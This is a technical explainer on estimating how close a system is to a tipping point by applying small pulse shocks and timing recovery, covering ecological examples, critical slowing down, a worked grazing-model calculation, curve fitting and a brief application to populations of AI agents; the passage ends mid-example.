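# Measuring resilience by deliberate perturbation and recovery rate

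## What a recovery test measures

A recovery test estimates how stable a system is by giving it a small shock and timing its return to normal. The idea comes mostly from ecology, where lakes, fisheries and grasslands can look much the same for decades and then collapse within a few years. In mathematical models of such collapses, a system recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly as it nears the tipping point. If real systems behave the same way, a slow recovery is a warning. Medical researchers have applied the same reasoning to frail patients, and it may also suit large groups of interacting AI agents.

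Suppose a tank holds about 100 grams of algae, in water that flows in with fresh nutrients and flows out at the same rate. Algae divide, die and wash out all the time, but gains and losses balance, so the total stays put. An experimenter removes a tenth of the algae, changes nothing else, and measures the biomass every day until it is back. In the simplest case the gap between the present biomass and the normal biomass shrinks by the same fraction every day, which makes the return exponential:

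$$\text{gap}(t) = \text{gap}(0) \cdot e^{-\lambda t}$$

The recovery rate is λ, and 1/λ is the relaxation time, which is how long the gap takes to shrink to about 37% of its initial size. At a recovery rate of 0.5 per day, a 10-gram gap shrinks to 3.7 grams after two days and 1.4 grams after four.

The experimenter then makes conditions worse, say by speeding up the flow so that more algae wash out. Once the tank has settled at 95 grams, she removes a tenth again. This time the gap takes ten days to shrink to 37%, so the recovery rate is now 0.1 per day. The numbers are invented, but they show the method's appeal, because the recovery rate has dropped by 80% and the biomass by only 5%. Veraart, Faassen and colleagues ran this kind of test on a real microcosm (a small laboratory ecosystem) in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*.

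### Valleys, ridges and tipping points

The usual way to picture all this is a ball in a valley. The position of the ball stands for the state variable, the quantity whose return the experimenter times, here the biomass. The valley floor is the stable state. A shock pushes the ball up the side, and the slope brings it back. It helps to imagine the ball moving through thick syrup, so that it does not roll past the bottom and its speed depends only on the slope beneath it. (Some systems do overshoot. A raft rocks before it comes to rest, and predator and prey numbers can swing up and down on their way back. In those cases the test has to time how fast the swings die down.)

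The valley may have a ridge on either side. A ball pushed partway up rolls back, but one pushed over the top ends up somewhere else. The basin of attraction is the set of all positions from which the ball returns to the same valley floor. The ecologist Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, called it the domain of attraction and argued that ecologists had paid too much attention to the valley floor and too little to the boundary.

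The landscape itself can also change shape. In the tank, the flow of water decides how deep the valley is and where the ridges stand, and a slowly changing condition like this is the control parameter. For a lake it might be the amount of phosphorus washing in from farmland. As the control parameter moves in the wrong direction, the valley gets shallower and a ridge comes closer to the floor. At some value the floor and the ridge top meet and the valley is gone. That value is the tipping point. (Mathematicians call the most common version a fold bifurcation, and van Nes and Scheffer (2007), in *Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates*, describe it from the other direction, as the parameter value at which a stable and an unstable equilibrium appear together.)

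A system can collapse before it reaches the tipping point. Near that point, an ordinary storm or a dry summer can be enough to cause the collapse. The control parameter determines how large a shock the system can withstand, but the timing of a larger shock is a matter of chance.

Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, explain the same thing with a raft. The movements of people standing on it are the fast disturbances, and a heavy weight on top is the slow condition. Adding weight narrows the range of movement the raft can tolerate, until it flips no matter where anyone stands. If the weight hung underneath, the raft would sink gradually and everyone could see the trouble coming. With the weight on top, the raft may flip long before it would have sunk, and with little warning.

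The average state is a poor guide to stability because it gives the location of the valley floor, but not how steep the sides are or how near the ridge is. In an extreme case that Ludwig and colleagues work through, the stable state stays at exactly zero while the ridges on both sides close in until the basin vanishes. In most models the floor does move. A harvested plant population, for example, thins out gradually as harvesting increases, and then crashes. But someone who doesn't know at what point the crash will happen can't tell from the gradual decline how much margin remains.

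Holling's main evidence that this happens outside models came from the fisheries of the Great Lakes. The catch of lake trout in Lake Michigan fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then fell to almost nothing by the 1950s. The collapse was apparently triggered by the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread into the lakes through a canal and was still rare at the time. Holling inferred that decades of fishing had shrunk the trout's basin of attraction without any obvious sign of trouble, so that a small additional source of deaths was enough to cause the collapse. He also pointed to herring and whitefish stocks elsewhere in the Great Lakes that did not recover after fishing eased, as would be expected if they had moved into a different basin of attraction.

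This reading is plausible, but nobody measured the basin. Catches also reflect the number of fish imperfectly, since crews can keep a catch steady for a while by working harder, and Holling conceded that catch figures exaggerate how sudden such drops are. A recovery test would have provided a different kind of evidence, by removing a known number of trout in 1910 and again in 1935 and comparing the recoveries.

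### Two meanings of "resilience"

Ecologists use the word "resilience" for two different properties, and a recovery test measures only one of them directly.

In 1973 Holling used "resilience" for the ability of a system to absorb change and persist, and "stability" for how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. Other ecologists, including Stuart Pimm in 1984, then used "resilience" for the speed of return, so for some years the word had both meanings. *Return times and resilience* quotes Pimm's later description of resilience as "how fast a variable that has been displaced from equilibrium returns to it".

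Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, gave the two properties separate names. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance near a steady state together with the speed of return, though most later authors use the term only for the speed. Ecological resilience is "the magnitude of disturbance that can be absorbed" before the system shifts to a different regime. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review from June 2026, still builds on both concepts.

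In the valley picture, engineering resilience depends on how steeply the ground rises near the floor, and ecological resilience depends on where the ridge is. Ecological resilience can be measured by the ridge's distance from the floor, which limits how far a single push can move the ball and still have it roll back, or by the ridge's height above the floor, which determines how much effort it takes to get the ball over. Holling proposed versions of both measures in 1973, and *Microbiome assembly statistics toward ecosystem-scale insights, forecasting, and management*, an April 2026 paper on microbial communities, still treats the width and depth of a basin as alternative measures of ecological resilience. In this reference, ecological resilience means the largest shock from which the system returns, which is closer to the width.

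(There is also a small trap in the units. Some authors, including CASCADIS's *Resilience*, define engineering resilience as the time that the return takes, and then a bigger number means a less resilient system. A recovery rate runs the other way.)

An operator or a lake manager usually wants to know the system's ecological resilience, which is the largest shock it can take and still recover. Measuring that directly means applying larger and larger shocks until one causes a collapse. A recovery test avoids this by measuring how fast the system returns after a harmless shock. The test relies on recovery slowing as ecological resilience falls. This happens in many models because the same change in conditions that brings the tipping point closer also weakens the forces that return the system to equilibrium.

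Ludwig and colleagues say that Pimm's and Holling's definitions of resilience conflict, and that the link between return times and resilience is "not completely straightforward". Pimm's definition applies to small displacements, where the pull back towards equilibrium is roughly proportional to the distance from it. Holling's concerns what happens near the ridge, far from where a small shock takes the system.

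The size of a shock affects how long recovery takes. The ground is flat at the top of a ridge as well as at the bottom of a valley, so a ball pushed almost to the top will linger there before rolling back. A long return time can therefore mean either that the valley has become shallow or that this particular shock pushed the ball nearly to the top of the ridge. Both are bad signs, but a recovery rate is meant to capture only the first. Keeping the shocks small and equal in size makes it much easier to compare tests.

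The method also assumes that the system has another state to fall into. Holling noted that if a system has only one stable state, speed of return is the only kind of resilience to measure. Slow recovery in such a system is a nuisance, but it doesn't mean that a collapse is near.

### Pulses, presses and watching from outside

Removing a tenth of the algae once is a pulse perturbation, a brief shock after which conditions go back to what they were. Speeding up the flow of water and leaving it that way is a press perturbation. In the valley picture, a pulse moves the ball, while a press usually reshapes the landscape. The tank experiment needs a press to bring the system closer to its tipping point and a pulse at each stage to measure how quickly it recovers.

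Pulse and press disturbances differ in duration, and either can be strong or weak. *Transient recovery dynamics of a predator–prey system under press and pulse disturbances* describes a laboratory system that received a pulse and a press in separate runs. In the undisturbed control, the experimenters diluted the culture tenfold every day. For the pulse, they diluted it 2,500-fold on day 15 only. For the press, they raised the dilution to 40-fold from day 22 to day 32. The pulse was far stronger than a recovery test would normally require, while the press was milder but lasted about ten days.

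People often confuse the terms "pulse" and "press", which *Sampling to differentiate between pulse and press perturbations* attributes to not distinguishing a cause from its effect. A cause that lasts an hour can have an effect that lasts for years. In a recovery test, the cause has to be short, and the experimenter measures how long the effect lasts.

A good pulse changes the system's state without changing its control parameter. Holling described lakes that received sewage until the authorities diverted it. The lakes improved only gradually, because nutrients had built up in the sediment. Someone who treated the sewage as a pulse and timed the recovery would mostly have measured how long the sediment took to release those nutrients, because the sewage had changed the control parameter as well as the state.

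Active probing means applying pulses and timing the return. Passive monitoring instead uses the small random disturbances that every system already receives, from weather, chance deaths or uneven demand. If the system recovers slowly, the effects of one disturbance are still present when the next arrives. The fluctuations in the record then tend to get larger (higher variance), and each measurement tends to be more like the one before it (higher autocorrelation).

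Passive monitoring avoids the risk of a deliberate shock but gives less direct evidence of resilience. In *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances as an Indicator for Loss of Ecosystem Resilience*, van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues (2017) point out that variance and autocorrelation can rise because the weather has changed, even if the system is no nearer to tipping. They consider timing the recovery from a small experimental disturbance the most reliable way to detect that a system is recovering more slowly as it nears a tipping point. But such a disturbance can be impractical to apply. Their example is a coral reef, where nobody can remove a fixed percentage of the coral across the whole reef to see how fast it grows back.

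### Why populations of AI agents

An agent population is a group of many AI agents that affect one another's behaviour. The agents here usually run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text and able to write, plan and operate other software. A few hundred agents might divide up a programming project, pass work to one another and check one another's results.

Such a group could tip if its workload rose until agents started handing over unfinished work. Other agents would then spend their time on repairs and complete fewer tasks, so the backlog would grow and even more work would be handed over unfinished. The group could clear a temporary backlog by itself up to some workload, beyond which the backlog would keep growing. The state variable could be the share of tasks completed, and the control parameter could be the workload. A pulse could be a short burst of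 extra tasks, or switching off a tenth of the agents for a few minutes.

Recovery tests are attractive for software agents mainly because they are practical to run. Ludwig and colleagues discuss whether the Baltic Sea, loaded with phosphorus since the industrial revolution, could flip into a murkier state that would persist even if the pollution stopped. There is only one Baltic, and they call a deliberate demonstration "unthinkable as an experiment". An operator of software agents can save the state of the whole group, start fifty copies from it, shock each one and delete them afterwards. The operator can push some copies past the tipping point to find where it is and whether recovery slowed as they approached it. Running the copies takes computing time, but this is a small drawback compared with polluting a sea.

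A copy leaves out whatever the operator doesn't control, such as human customers, outside websites and other companies' agents, and a reset can't unsend an email. A given agent population also may not have a stable state to return to. If the agents keep learning or accumulating notes, their normal behavior may have changed by the end of the test, so an operator would have to work out what counts as recovery before timing it.

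## Why recovery slows near a tipping point

A short calculus derivation shows why recovery should slow as a system nears a tipping point, and how steeply. It can also be used to estimate where the tipping point lies from recovery rates measured while the system is still some distance from it.

### From the equation to the recovery rate

Let x be the state variable and c the control parameter, and suppose that together they determine how fast x changes:

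$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, c)$$

In the tank of algae, x would be the biomass, c the flow of water, and f the algae's growth minus their losses. Call the stable state x\*. Gains and losses balance there, so f(x\*, c) = 0. A small shock moves the system to x\* + ε, where ε is the gap. Any smooth curve looks straight if one zooms in far enough, so close to x\* the value of f is roughly its slope, f′(x\*), times the gap:

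$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} \approx f'(x^*)\,\varepsilon \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon(0)\, e^{f'(x^*)\,t}$$

If the slope is negative, the gap closes exponentially, and the recovery rate is λ = −f′(x\*). (Many papers leave out the minus sign. Their recovery rates are negative and rise towards zero.)

With the control parameter held fixed, the curve of f against x crosses zero at every equilibrium. It crosses downwards at the valley floor, because a biomass slightly below the equilibrium value grows and one slightly above it shrinks. It crosses upwards at the ridge, because a system on either side moves away. If the ridge is at a lower biomass than the floor, as it is for a population that can crash, the curve forms a hump above zero between them.

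Heavier grazing or faster water flow lowers the whole curve. As the hump sinks, the two crossings move closer together until they meet at the top of the hump, where the curve just touches zero. The curve is flat there, so its slope is zero and so is λ. This meeting point is the fold, and the decline of λ as the system approaches it is called critical slowing down.

Van Nes and Scheffer credit the ecologist Wissel with proving, in 1984, that the recovery rate falls to zero at such thresholds in all models built from continuous differential equations. Their explanation works for other thresholds as well as folds. A stable state that becomes unstable has to pass through a point where it is neither, and at that point a small displacement neither shrinks nor grows. The rate changes continuously, so there must be a stretch beforehand in which it declines towards zero. (Some collapses happen without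 any equilibrium losing its stability in this way, and the argument doesn't cover them.)

Most real systems have more than one variable, so they have several recovery rates, one for each independent way the system can be out of balance. The slowest rate determines how long full recovery takes, because the other parts of the disturbance die away sooner. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2024) therefore define the recovery rate by the slowest one in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*.

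The proof does not show how early the decline becomes noticeable. If the rate stayed level until just before the threshold, a recovery test would be of little use. Van Nes and Scheffer therefore examined six ecological models and also simulated the pulse experiment in them. Three models have a fold; they describe vegetation under grazing, nutrient recycling, and water plants in shallow lakes. The other three, including a model of two competing species, have a transcritical bifurcation, a threshold at which two equilibria cross. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reports that recovery in these models typically began to slow far from the threshold, and that the rate declined smoothly to zero.

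### How steeply the rate falls

Near its top, almost any smooth hump is close to a parabola, f ≈ h − ay², where y is the distance from the top, h is the hump's height above zero and a describes how sharply it curves. This parabola crosses zero at y = ±√(h/a), and its slope at the upper crossing gives λ = 2√(ah). The height h shrinks roughly in proportion to the distance that the control parameter still has to go, so near a fold

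$$\lambda \propto \sqrt{c_{\text{tip}} - c} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda^2 \propto c_{\text{tip}} - c$$

The recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the fold, so it falls slowly at first and steeply at the end. The system still recovers at half its original rate when the control parameter is three quarters of the way to the fold, and at a tenth when it is 99% of the way.

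The parabola also connects the recovery rate to ecological resilience. The distance from the valley floor to the ridge is 2√(h/a). Both this distance and λ shrink in proportion to √h, so the ratio of λ to the distance stays constant at a. Near a fold, halving the recovery rate therefore means halving the largest shock the system can take. How far this holds away from the fold depends on the model. Scheffer and colleagues say that in realistic models the recovery rate and the largest tolerable shock always fall together, and that the relation is often close to a straight line.

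Simulations agree well with the predicted square-root relationship. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022) models friendly and hostile relations between states, in which peace can tip into general war. The recovery rate in the peaceful state fits 0.2 times the remaining distance to the tipping point raised to the power 0.51, close to the theoretical power of 0.5. This result tests the mathematics but provides little evidence about real wars, because the numbers come from the model.

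A transcritical bifurcation follows a different law. Suppose grazers eat a fixed fraction c of a plant population per unit of time, and the plants would otherwise grow at a rate of 1 when sparse and level off at a biomass of 10:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\left(1 - \frac{x}{10}\right) - cx$$

There are two equilibria, x = 0 and x = 10(1 − c). The second is stable while c is below 1, and its recovery rate λ is exactly 1 − c. At c = 1 the two equilibria meet, and above that the empty state is the stable one, so the plants die out. As c rises, λ falls linearly, whereas near a fold λ² falls linearly. But the biomass also falls linearly here, and both it and λ drop by 80% between c = 0.5 and c = 0.9, so weighing the plants would give the same warning as timing their recovery.

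At a Hopf bifurcation, a steady state gives way to a permanent cycle, such as predator and prey numbers that keep rising and falling. As a system nears this threshold, the swings after a shock take longer and longer to die out. Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, group the Hopf bifurcation with the transcritical one because in both cases, close to the threshold, the recovery rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance.

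Further from a Hopf bifurcation, the recovery rate may not fall as the system moves toward it. *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues, 2013) uses a standard model of a consumer eating a resource, where the control parameter K is the amount of resource the environment can support. With the paper's parameter values, the consumer can survive once K exceeds 1, and the Hopf bifurcation, where cycles begin, is at K = 2.6. By this report's calculation, the recovery rate rises from about 0.013 at K = 1.2 to a peak of about 0.10 near K = 1.6, then falls to 0.047 at K = 2.0 and 0.013 at K = 2.4.

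In this system, recovery is faster at K = 1.5 than at K = 1.2, even though 1.5 is closer to the threshold. Recovery is slow at K = 1.2 because the consumer can barely survive. The swings that eventually become permanent determine the recovery rate only at higher K. In other systems, the slowing could be confined to a much narrower range near the threshold, because the motion that eventually becomes unstable may at first die out faster than most others.

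Exactly at a threshold, the return is no longer exponential. The linear term has vanished, and the gap closes only through the weaker terms that the derivation ignored. For a fold or a simple transcritical bifurcation, *Universal finite-time scaling in the transcritical, saddle-node, and pitchfork discrete and continuous* (2024) gives a gap that eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so each further halving takes about twice as long as the one before. (At a fold this applies only to pushes away from the ridge. A push in the other direction never comes back.)

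The same reasoning covers systems that change in discrete steps, such as insects with one generation a year. A common threshold in these systems is period doubling, where a steady level turns into an alternation between high and low years. *A phenomenological description of critical slowing down at period-doubling bifurcations* (2026) reports simulations in which the number of steps to recover grew in inverse proportion to the distance from the threshold, with a fitted exponent of −1.00. The recovery rate therefore also falls in a straight line as the system nears this threshold.

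### A worked example

The grazing model among van Nes and Scheffer's six goes back to work by Noy-Meir and May in the 1970s, and ecologists still use it as the textbook case of a fold. In May's form, with the growth rate set to 1 and the carrying capacity (the biomass at which ungrazed vegetation levels off) set to 10, it reads

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = X\left(1 - \frac{X}{10}\right) - \frac{cX^2}{X^2 + 1}$$

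X is the biomass of vegetation. The first term is its growth. The second is the grazing rate, which approaches a maximum of c when vegetation is plentiful and drops sharply when it becomes sparse. The control parameter is c.

The recovery rate at a stable state follows from differentiating the right-hand side:

$$\lambda = \frac{2X^*}{10} - 1 + \frac{2cX^*}{(X^{*2} + 1)^2}$$

The values below are this report's own calculations. For each c, the largest solution of the growth equation set to zero is the stable state, and the next largest is the ridge. Substituting the stable state into the formula gives λ.

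| Grazing rate c | Biomass at the stable state | Biomass at the ridge | Recovery rate λ | Relaxation time 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 7.88 | none | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 2.0 | 7.32 | 2.00 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 6.59 | 2.89 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 2.5 | 5.84 | 3.69 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 2.6 | 5.00 | 4.56 | 0.04 | 26 |

The fold lies at c ≈ 2.604. Between c = 2.0 and c = 2.5, biomass falls by 20% and the recovery rate by 59%, so the recovery rate gives the clearer warning. Recovery starts to slow even before collapse is possible. The second, overgrazed state doesn't exist until c reaches about 1.79, so there is no ridge at c = 1.7.

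In this model, the recovery rate is also nearly proportional to the size of the basin, measured as the distance from the stable state to the ridge. λ divided by that distance is between 0.088 and 0.090 in all four rows that have a ridge, even though the parabola is only expected to be accurate near the fold. At c = 2.6 the distance is 0.44, or about 9% of the biomass, so removing a tenth of the vegetation, as the experimenter did in the tank, would push this system over the ridge.

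To locate the fold from two tests, one squares the recovery rates and extends a straight line through the squares to zero. λ² is 0.1107 at c = 2.3 and 0.0370 at c = 2.5, so it drops by 0.0737 as c rises by 0.2. At that pace, λ² reaches zero after c rises by another 0.100, which puts the tipping point at c = 2.600. This estimate is off by less than 0.01. Tests at c = 1.7 and c = 2.0, much further from the tipping point, still give about 2.59.

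Wissel proposed this kind of extrapolation in 1984, and later modellers have repeated it successfully. *Tipping points in fitness landscape of heterogeneous populations* (2024) fits a straight line to the inverse square of the recovery time in an evolutionary model. The line reaches zero at a parameter value of 85.6, and the exact threshold is about 85.5. Like the grazing example, this calculation has no noise and uses a model already known to have a fold, so it is close to a best case for the method.

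Choosing the wrong law has a large effect on the estimated tipping point. If the experimenter assumed the grazing threshold was transcritical and extended λ in a straight line instead of λ², the tests at 2.3 and 2.5 would give a tipping point of about 2.77, and those at 1.7 and 2.0 would give about 3.31. Both estimates are dangerous because they are too high, so the system would tip before the experimenter expected it to. The opposite mistake, using λ² where λ itself falls linearly, predicts the threshold too early and leads only to some unnecessary caution.

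Two recovery rates alone can't show which law applies. Kéfi and colleagues suggest also looking at the state variable. Before a transcritical bifurcation, at least one variable is clearly heading for zero; before a Hopf bifurcation, the system oscillates as it recovers; and before a fold, there is usually little to notice. A third or fourth test also helps, since the points should form a straight line under one law and a curve under the other.

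Measurement error matters more the further the tests are from the tipping point. If each recovery rate can be wrong by 10% in either direction, the pair at 2.3 and 2.5 gives a tipping point anywhere from 2.56 to 2.70, while the pair at 1.7 and 2.0 gives anything from 2.24 to about 26. The second range is wide because the two measured rates may be almost equal, and a nearly level line through them reaches zero very far from the tests. An experimenter far from the threshold can show that recovery has slowed, but needs very precise rates, or many of them, to locate the threshold.

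The same restrictions apply to simpler objects. Radisson and Kanso (2023), in *Dynamic behavior of elastic strips near shape transition*, simulated a buckled strip that changes shape when its clamped ends turn. Turning only one end makes the strip snap at a fold, while turning both ends the same way produces a smooth transition with a different scaling. A straight line through two measurements is enough to anticipate either transition, but only close to the threshold and only if one already knows which scaling applies.

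All of this assumes that the control parameter stays constant during each test. If it keeps changing, the system lags behind and tips only after the parameter has passed the tipping point. According to *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011), this overshoot at a fold grows with the two-thirds power of the parameter's speed, so changing the parameter eight times as fast roughly quadruples the overshoot.

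Zhuge and colleagues report such a delay in a physical device, although at a Hopf bifurcation. The device is thermoacoustic, meaning that heat sets off loud pressure oscillations once the voltage is high enough. The oscillations began at 1.72 volts when the voltage rose by 20 millivolts per second, and at 1.87 volts when it rose by 60. The delay gives an operator no extra margin, because the old state has already lost its stability by the time the change becomes visible. Zhuge and colleagues cite this delay and the neglect of the higher-order terms as reasons why conventional methods misplace tipping points. Holding conditions steady before and during each pulse avoids the delay.

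### Slowing without a collapse

Van Nes and Scheffer say that slower recovery doesn't necessarily mean a system is about to switch to another state. Recovery also slows near a Hopf bifurcation, and the cycle that follows may be harmless. It can even slow without a bifurcation, if the system passes through a range of conditions in which it is merely more sensitive than usual.

Kéfi and colleagues made this point with the grazing model by changing only its carrying capacity. At a capacity of 10, the vegetation collapses at a fold. At 5.2, it declines steeply but without a jump, and the recovery rate still falls almost to zero. At 2, the vegetation thins gradually as grazing increases, with no threshold, and any change is reversible, yet recovery still slows over part of that increase.

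In that last version, λ falls from 1 with no grazing to 0.5 at c = 1, then rises again (this report's own calculation, like the figures that follow). Tests at c = 0.5 and c = 0.8 would give recovery rates of 0.68 and 0.53. Extending a straight line through the two values of λ² to zero would wrongly predict a collapse at c ≈ 1.28. A third test at c = 1 would reveal the error, because the system recovers at a rate of 0.50 there, while the line predicts 0.41.

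So the extrapolation can estimate a value for a tipping point that doesn't exist. Kéfi and colleagues conclude that slowing shows a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, whether or not the coming change is catastrophic. This is still useful to know, since a system that takes longer to recover from each shock is worse off either way. But treating slowing as a warning of collapse requires separate evidence of a second stable state, such as a similar system that has already tipped and failed to return.

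### Why one recovery rate says little

Van Nes and Scheffer also acknowledge that absolute recovery rates can't be compared between unlike systems. The grazing equation could describe grass, with time counted in weeks, or slow-growing shrubs, with time counted in years. At c = 2.5 the grass would recover at 0.19 per week and the shrubs at 0.19 per year, even though both would be equally close to the fold.

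Correcting for the pace of growth doesn't fully solve this. In the version with a carrying capacity of 2, the recovery rate reaches a minimum of 0.50 and the system never collapses. With a carrying capacity of 10, the rate is almost the same, 0.47, when c is 2.0, but the system will collapse if c rises to 2.604. A single test can't distinguish these cases because λ² depends on both the remaining distance to the tipping point and how quickly λ² falls as that distance shrinks, and both are unknown.

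Kéfi and colleagues describe the available indicators as relative measures, which make sense only when compared with a baseline from the same system. If recovery this year is half as fast as last year, the system has become less stable, but estimating its distance to the tipping point also requires knowing how far the control parameter moved in between.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) also argue, in *Estimating comparable distances to tipping points across mutualistic systems by scaled recovery rates*, that existing indicators show at best whether a given system is moving towards its tipping point. They propose multiplying the recovery rate by a scaling factor to make distances to the tipping point comparable across mutualistic systems, which are communities of species that benefit one another, such as plants and their pollinators. Their method covers one family of systems whose general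 structure ecologists can model. For a system without such a model, the experimenter has to measure how its recovery rate changes as conditions worsen.

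## How to apply a shock and estimate the recovery rate

To find out how a recovery rate changes as conditions worsen, an experimenter applies the same small pulse at two or more values of the control parameter and fits a curve to each recovery. Bad estimates usually come from mistakes made before the fitting, such as measuring the wrong thing or measuring it too rarely.

### Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

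The state variable must be measurable often without disturbing the system further, and it must reflect whichever part of the system is slow to recover. *Meta-analysis on pulse disturbances reveals differences in functional and compositional recovery* (Hillebrand and Kunze, 2020) pooled 508 pulse experiments on natural and semi-natural communities. It put recovery by the end of the experiments at 94% for abundance and 82% for biomass, but species composition had on average recovered very little, so measuring only biomass would have missed most of the lasting damage.

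Before the pulse, the experimenter records the state variable for long enough to learn its normal level and how much it fluctuates. The normal level can still drift during the test, which distorts the estimated recovery rate. The healthy tank of algae from earlier has 100 grams of biomass and a recovery rate of 0.5 per day, so four days after a 10-gram pulse it should be 1.4 grams below its normal level. If an ageing lamp is also lowering the biomass by half a gram per day, the tank will be 3.4 grams below its old level, and the recovery rate calculated from that gap will be 0.27 per day, just over half the true value.

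An undisturbed control solves this. A second tank under the same lamp would have drifted down to 98 grams, and the gap from that tank is 1.4 grams again. Hillebrand and Kunze accepted only experiments with a control that ran at the same time. They scored each date by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the disturbed plot to the control, which is zero when the two match and about −0.105 when the disturbed plot is 10% lower.

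*Resistance and Resilience of Species Composition* describes how much this matters in a species-rich meadow, where researchers left some plots unmown for years and then resumed the traditional management. Compared with reference plots in the same year, the neglected plots returned fairly quickly. Compared with the meadow's original state, most of them kept moving away, because the whole meadow was changing. (Years without mowing are a press, but a pulse test has the same problem with its baseline.)

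### Applying the pulse and timing the samples

The pulse should be short compared with the relaxation time, and the experimenter should remove the same fraction at every value of the control parameter. The pulse must be large enough to stand out from normal fluctuations but far too small to push the system into another stable state. If shocking the whole system is impossible, a local pulse may have to suffice, although van de Leemput and colleagues note that recovery then also depends on what spreads in from the surroundings.

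The relaxation time determines how often to sample. In the healthy tank it is two days, so after six days only 5% of the gap is left. That is half a gram, which is hard to distinguish from noise. In the experiments that Hillebrand and Kunze collected, the first sample after the disturbance came on average 8.5% of the way through the experiment. If such an experiment lasts ten relaxation times, more than half of the gap has closed by the first sample.

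It is hard to choose in advance how long to take readings, because the experimenter doesn't yet know the relaxation time, which gets longer as the tipping point approaches. Eight days is enough to see nearly the whole return in the healthy tank, but in the stressed tank, with a recovery rate of 0.1 per day, 45% of the gap remains after that time. A sensible schedule has several early readings and continues until the readings stop changing.

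The experimenter should apply a second pulse only after the system has recovered from the first. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015) identifies how far a system recovers between shocks as a key factor in whether it withstands a series of them. In the stressed tank, the effects of 10-gram pulses every ten days would accumulate until each pulse left the biomass nearly 16 grams below normal. In the healthy tank, the biomass would recover almost fully between pulses on the same schedule.

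Overlapping pulses also make the estimated recovery rate too high, which is dangerous because the system looks more resilient than it is. Suppose the stressed tank normally holds 95 grams and the experimenter removes a tenth. Ten days later, it has recovered to 91.5 grams. If she takes that as the new baseline and removes another tenth, the second gap appears to shrink to 37% of its initial size in about six days instead of ten. She would estimate a recovery rate of 0.16 per day when the true rate is 0.10, because the tank is still recovering from the first pulse as well.

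### Fitting the curve

The standard curve for a return is

$$x(t) = m + d\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here m is the level the system returns to and d is the displacement just after the pulse, which is negative if the pulse removed something. A program searches for the values of m, d and λ that minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve and the readings.

If m is already known, there is a simpler way. The logarithm of the gap falls in a straight line over time, and the slope of that line is −λ. Plotting it is a good way to see whether the return is exponential at all. But once the gap is about as small as the noise, its logarithm jumps around wildly, so the late readings should count for less. (A system that overshoots as it recovers needs a curve with an oscillation in it.)

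Estimating m and λ together works badly if the record is short, because the early part of a slow exponential looks much like a straight line. Suppose the experimenter measures the stressed tank right after the pulse, on day four and on day eight. The correct readings are 85.5, 88.6 and 90.7 grams, which give a recovery rate of 0.10. If the middle reading is 0.2 grams too low, the curve through the points has a recovery rate of 0.06 and levels off at 99 grams. If it is 0.2 grams too high, the recovery rate is 0.14.

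A control supplies m, which largely removes this problem. With m fixed at 95 grams, the same error in the middle reading changes the rate calculated from that reading only slightly, to 0.09 or 0.11.

### How far off a single fit can be

Suppose an experimenter tests the grazing model, in which the vegetation collapses at c ≈ 2.604. At c = 1.7 and again at c = 2.5, she cuts the biomass by 10% and samples it every second day. The system is subject to red noise, meaning random disturbances that tend to persist from one day to the next. Say the fitted recovery rates come out at 0.6 per day at c = 1.7 and 0.12 at c = 2.5. (These two results are invented, but the equation supplies the figures to compare them with.)

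The fitted rate falls to a fifth between c = 1.7 and c = 2.5, so the test clearly detects the loss of stability. The fit at c = 1.7 is almost exact, with a true rate of 0.58, but the fit at c = 2.5 is more than a third below the true rate of 0.19.

The size of the pulse would explain part of the error. At c = 2.5, a 10% cut moves the vegetation more than a quarter of the way to the ridge, and at that distance the pull back to equilibrium is weaker than in the linear approximation. The gap closes at a rate of only 0.14 right after the cut, and the rate rises towards 0.19 as the gap shrinks. Even without noise, an exponential fitted to the whole return would give about 0.17.

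Noise could easily account for the rest. The same random disturbances push a system further when it recovers slowly. If the noise is equally strong in both runs, the natural fluctuations at c = 2.5 are between 1.7 and 3 times as large as at c = 1.7, depending on how long each disturbance lasts. The pulse is also smaller at c = 2.5, because it removes a tenth of the biomass and there is less biomass to begin with. Pulse tests therefore tend to get less precise near the tipping point, where a good estimate matters most.

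Sampling is the weak point at c = 1.7. The gap shrinks to 31% of its initial size in two days and to 10% in four, so only a couple of readings contain much information about the rate, and a fit as good as 0.6 would be partly luck.

An error in one rate carries over to the estimated tipping point. Extending a straight line through the squares of the two fitted rates puts the fold at c = 2.53, but it is really at 2.604. The estimated distance from c = 2.5 is therefore only 0.03, when the true distance is 0.10. This error is at least on the safe side, because it places the collapse too early. If the fit at c = 2.5 were a third too high instead, the estimate would be about 2.7, which is past the real collapse.

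Averaging nine independent fits from repeated pulses cuts the random error to about a third of that of a single fit. Repetition leaves the bias from the pulse's size unchanged. A smaller pulse reduces this bias but is harder to see against the noise, so the experimenter needs more repetitions.

### Systems with several variables

The tank has one variable and one recovery rate. In a system with several rates, a pulse test can miss the slowest one altogether.

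Consider a meadow with two plant species that don't affect each other. The common species makes up 95% of the biomass and recovers at a rate of 1 per week. The rare one makes up the other 5% and recovers at 0.05 per week. The experimenter mows a tenth of each and then weighs the total. Measured as a share of the initial gap, what remains after t weeks is

$$0.95\,e^{-t} + 0.05\,e^{-0.05t}$$

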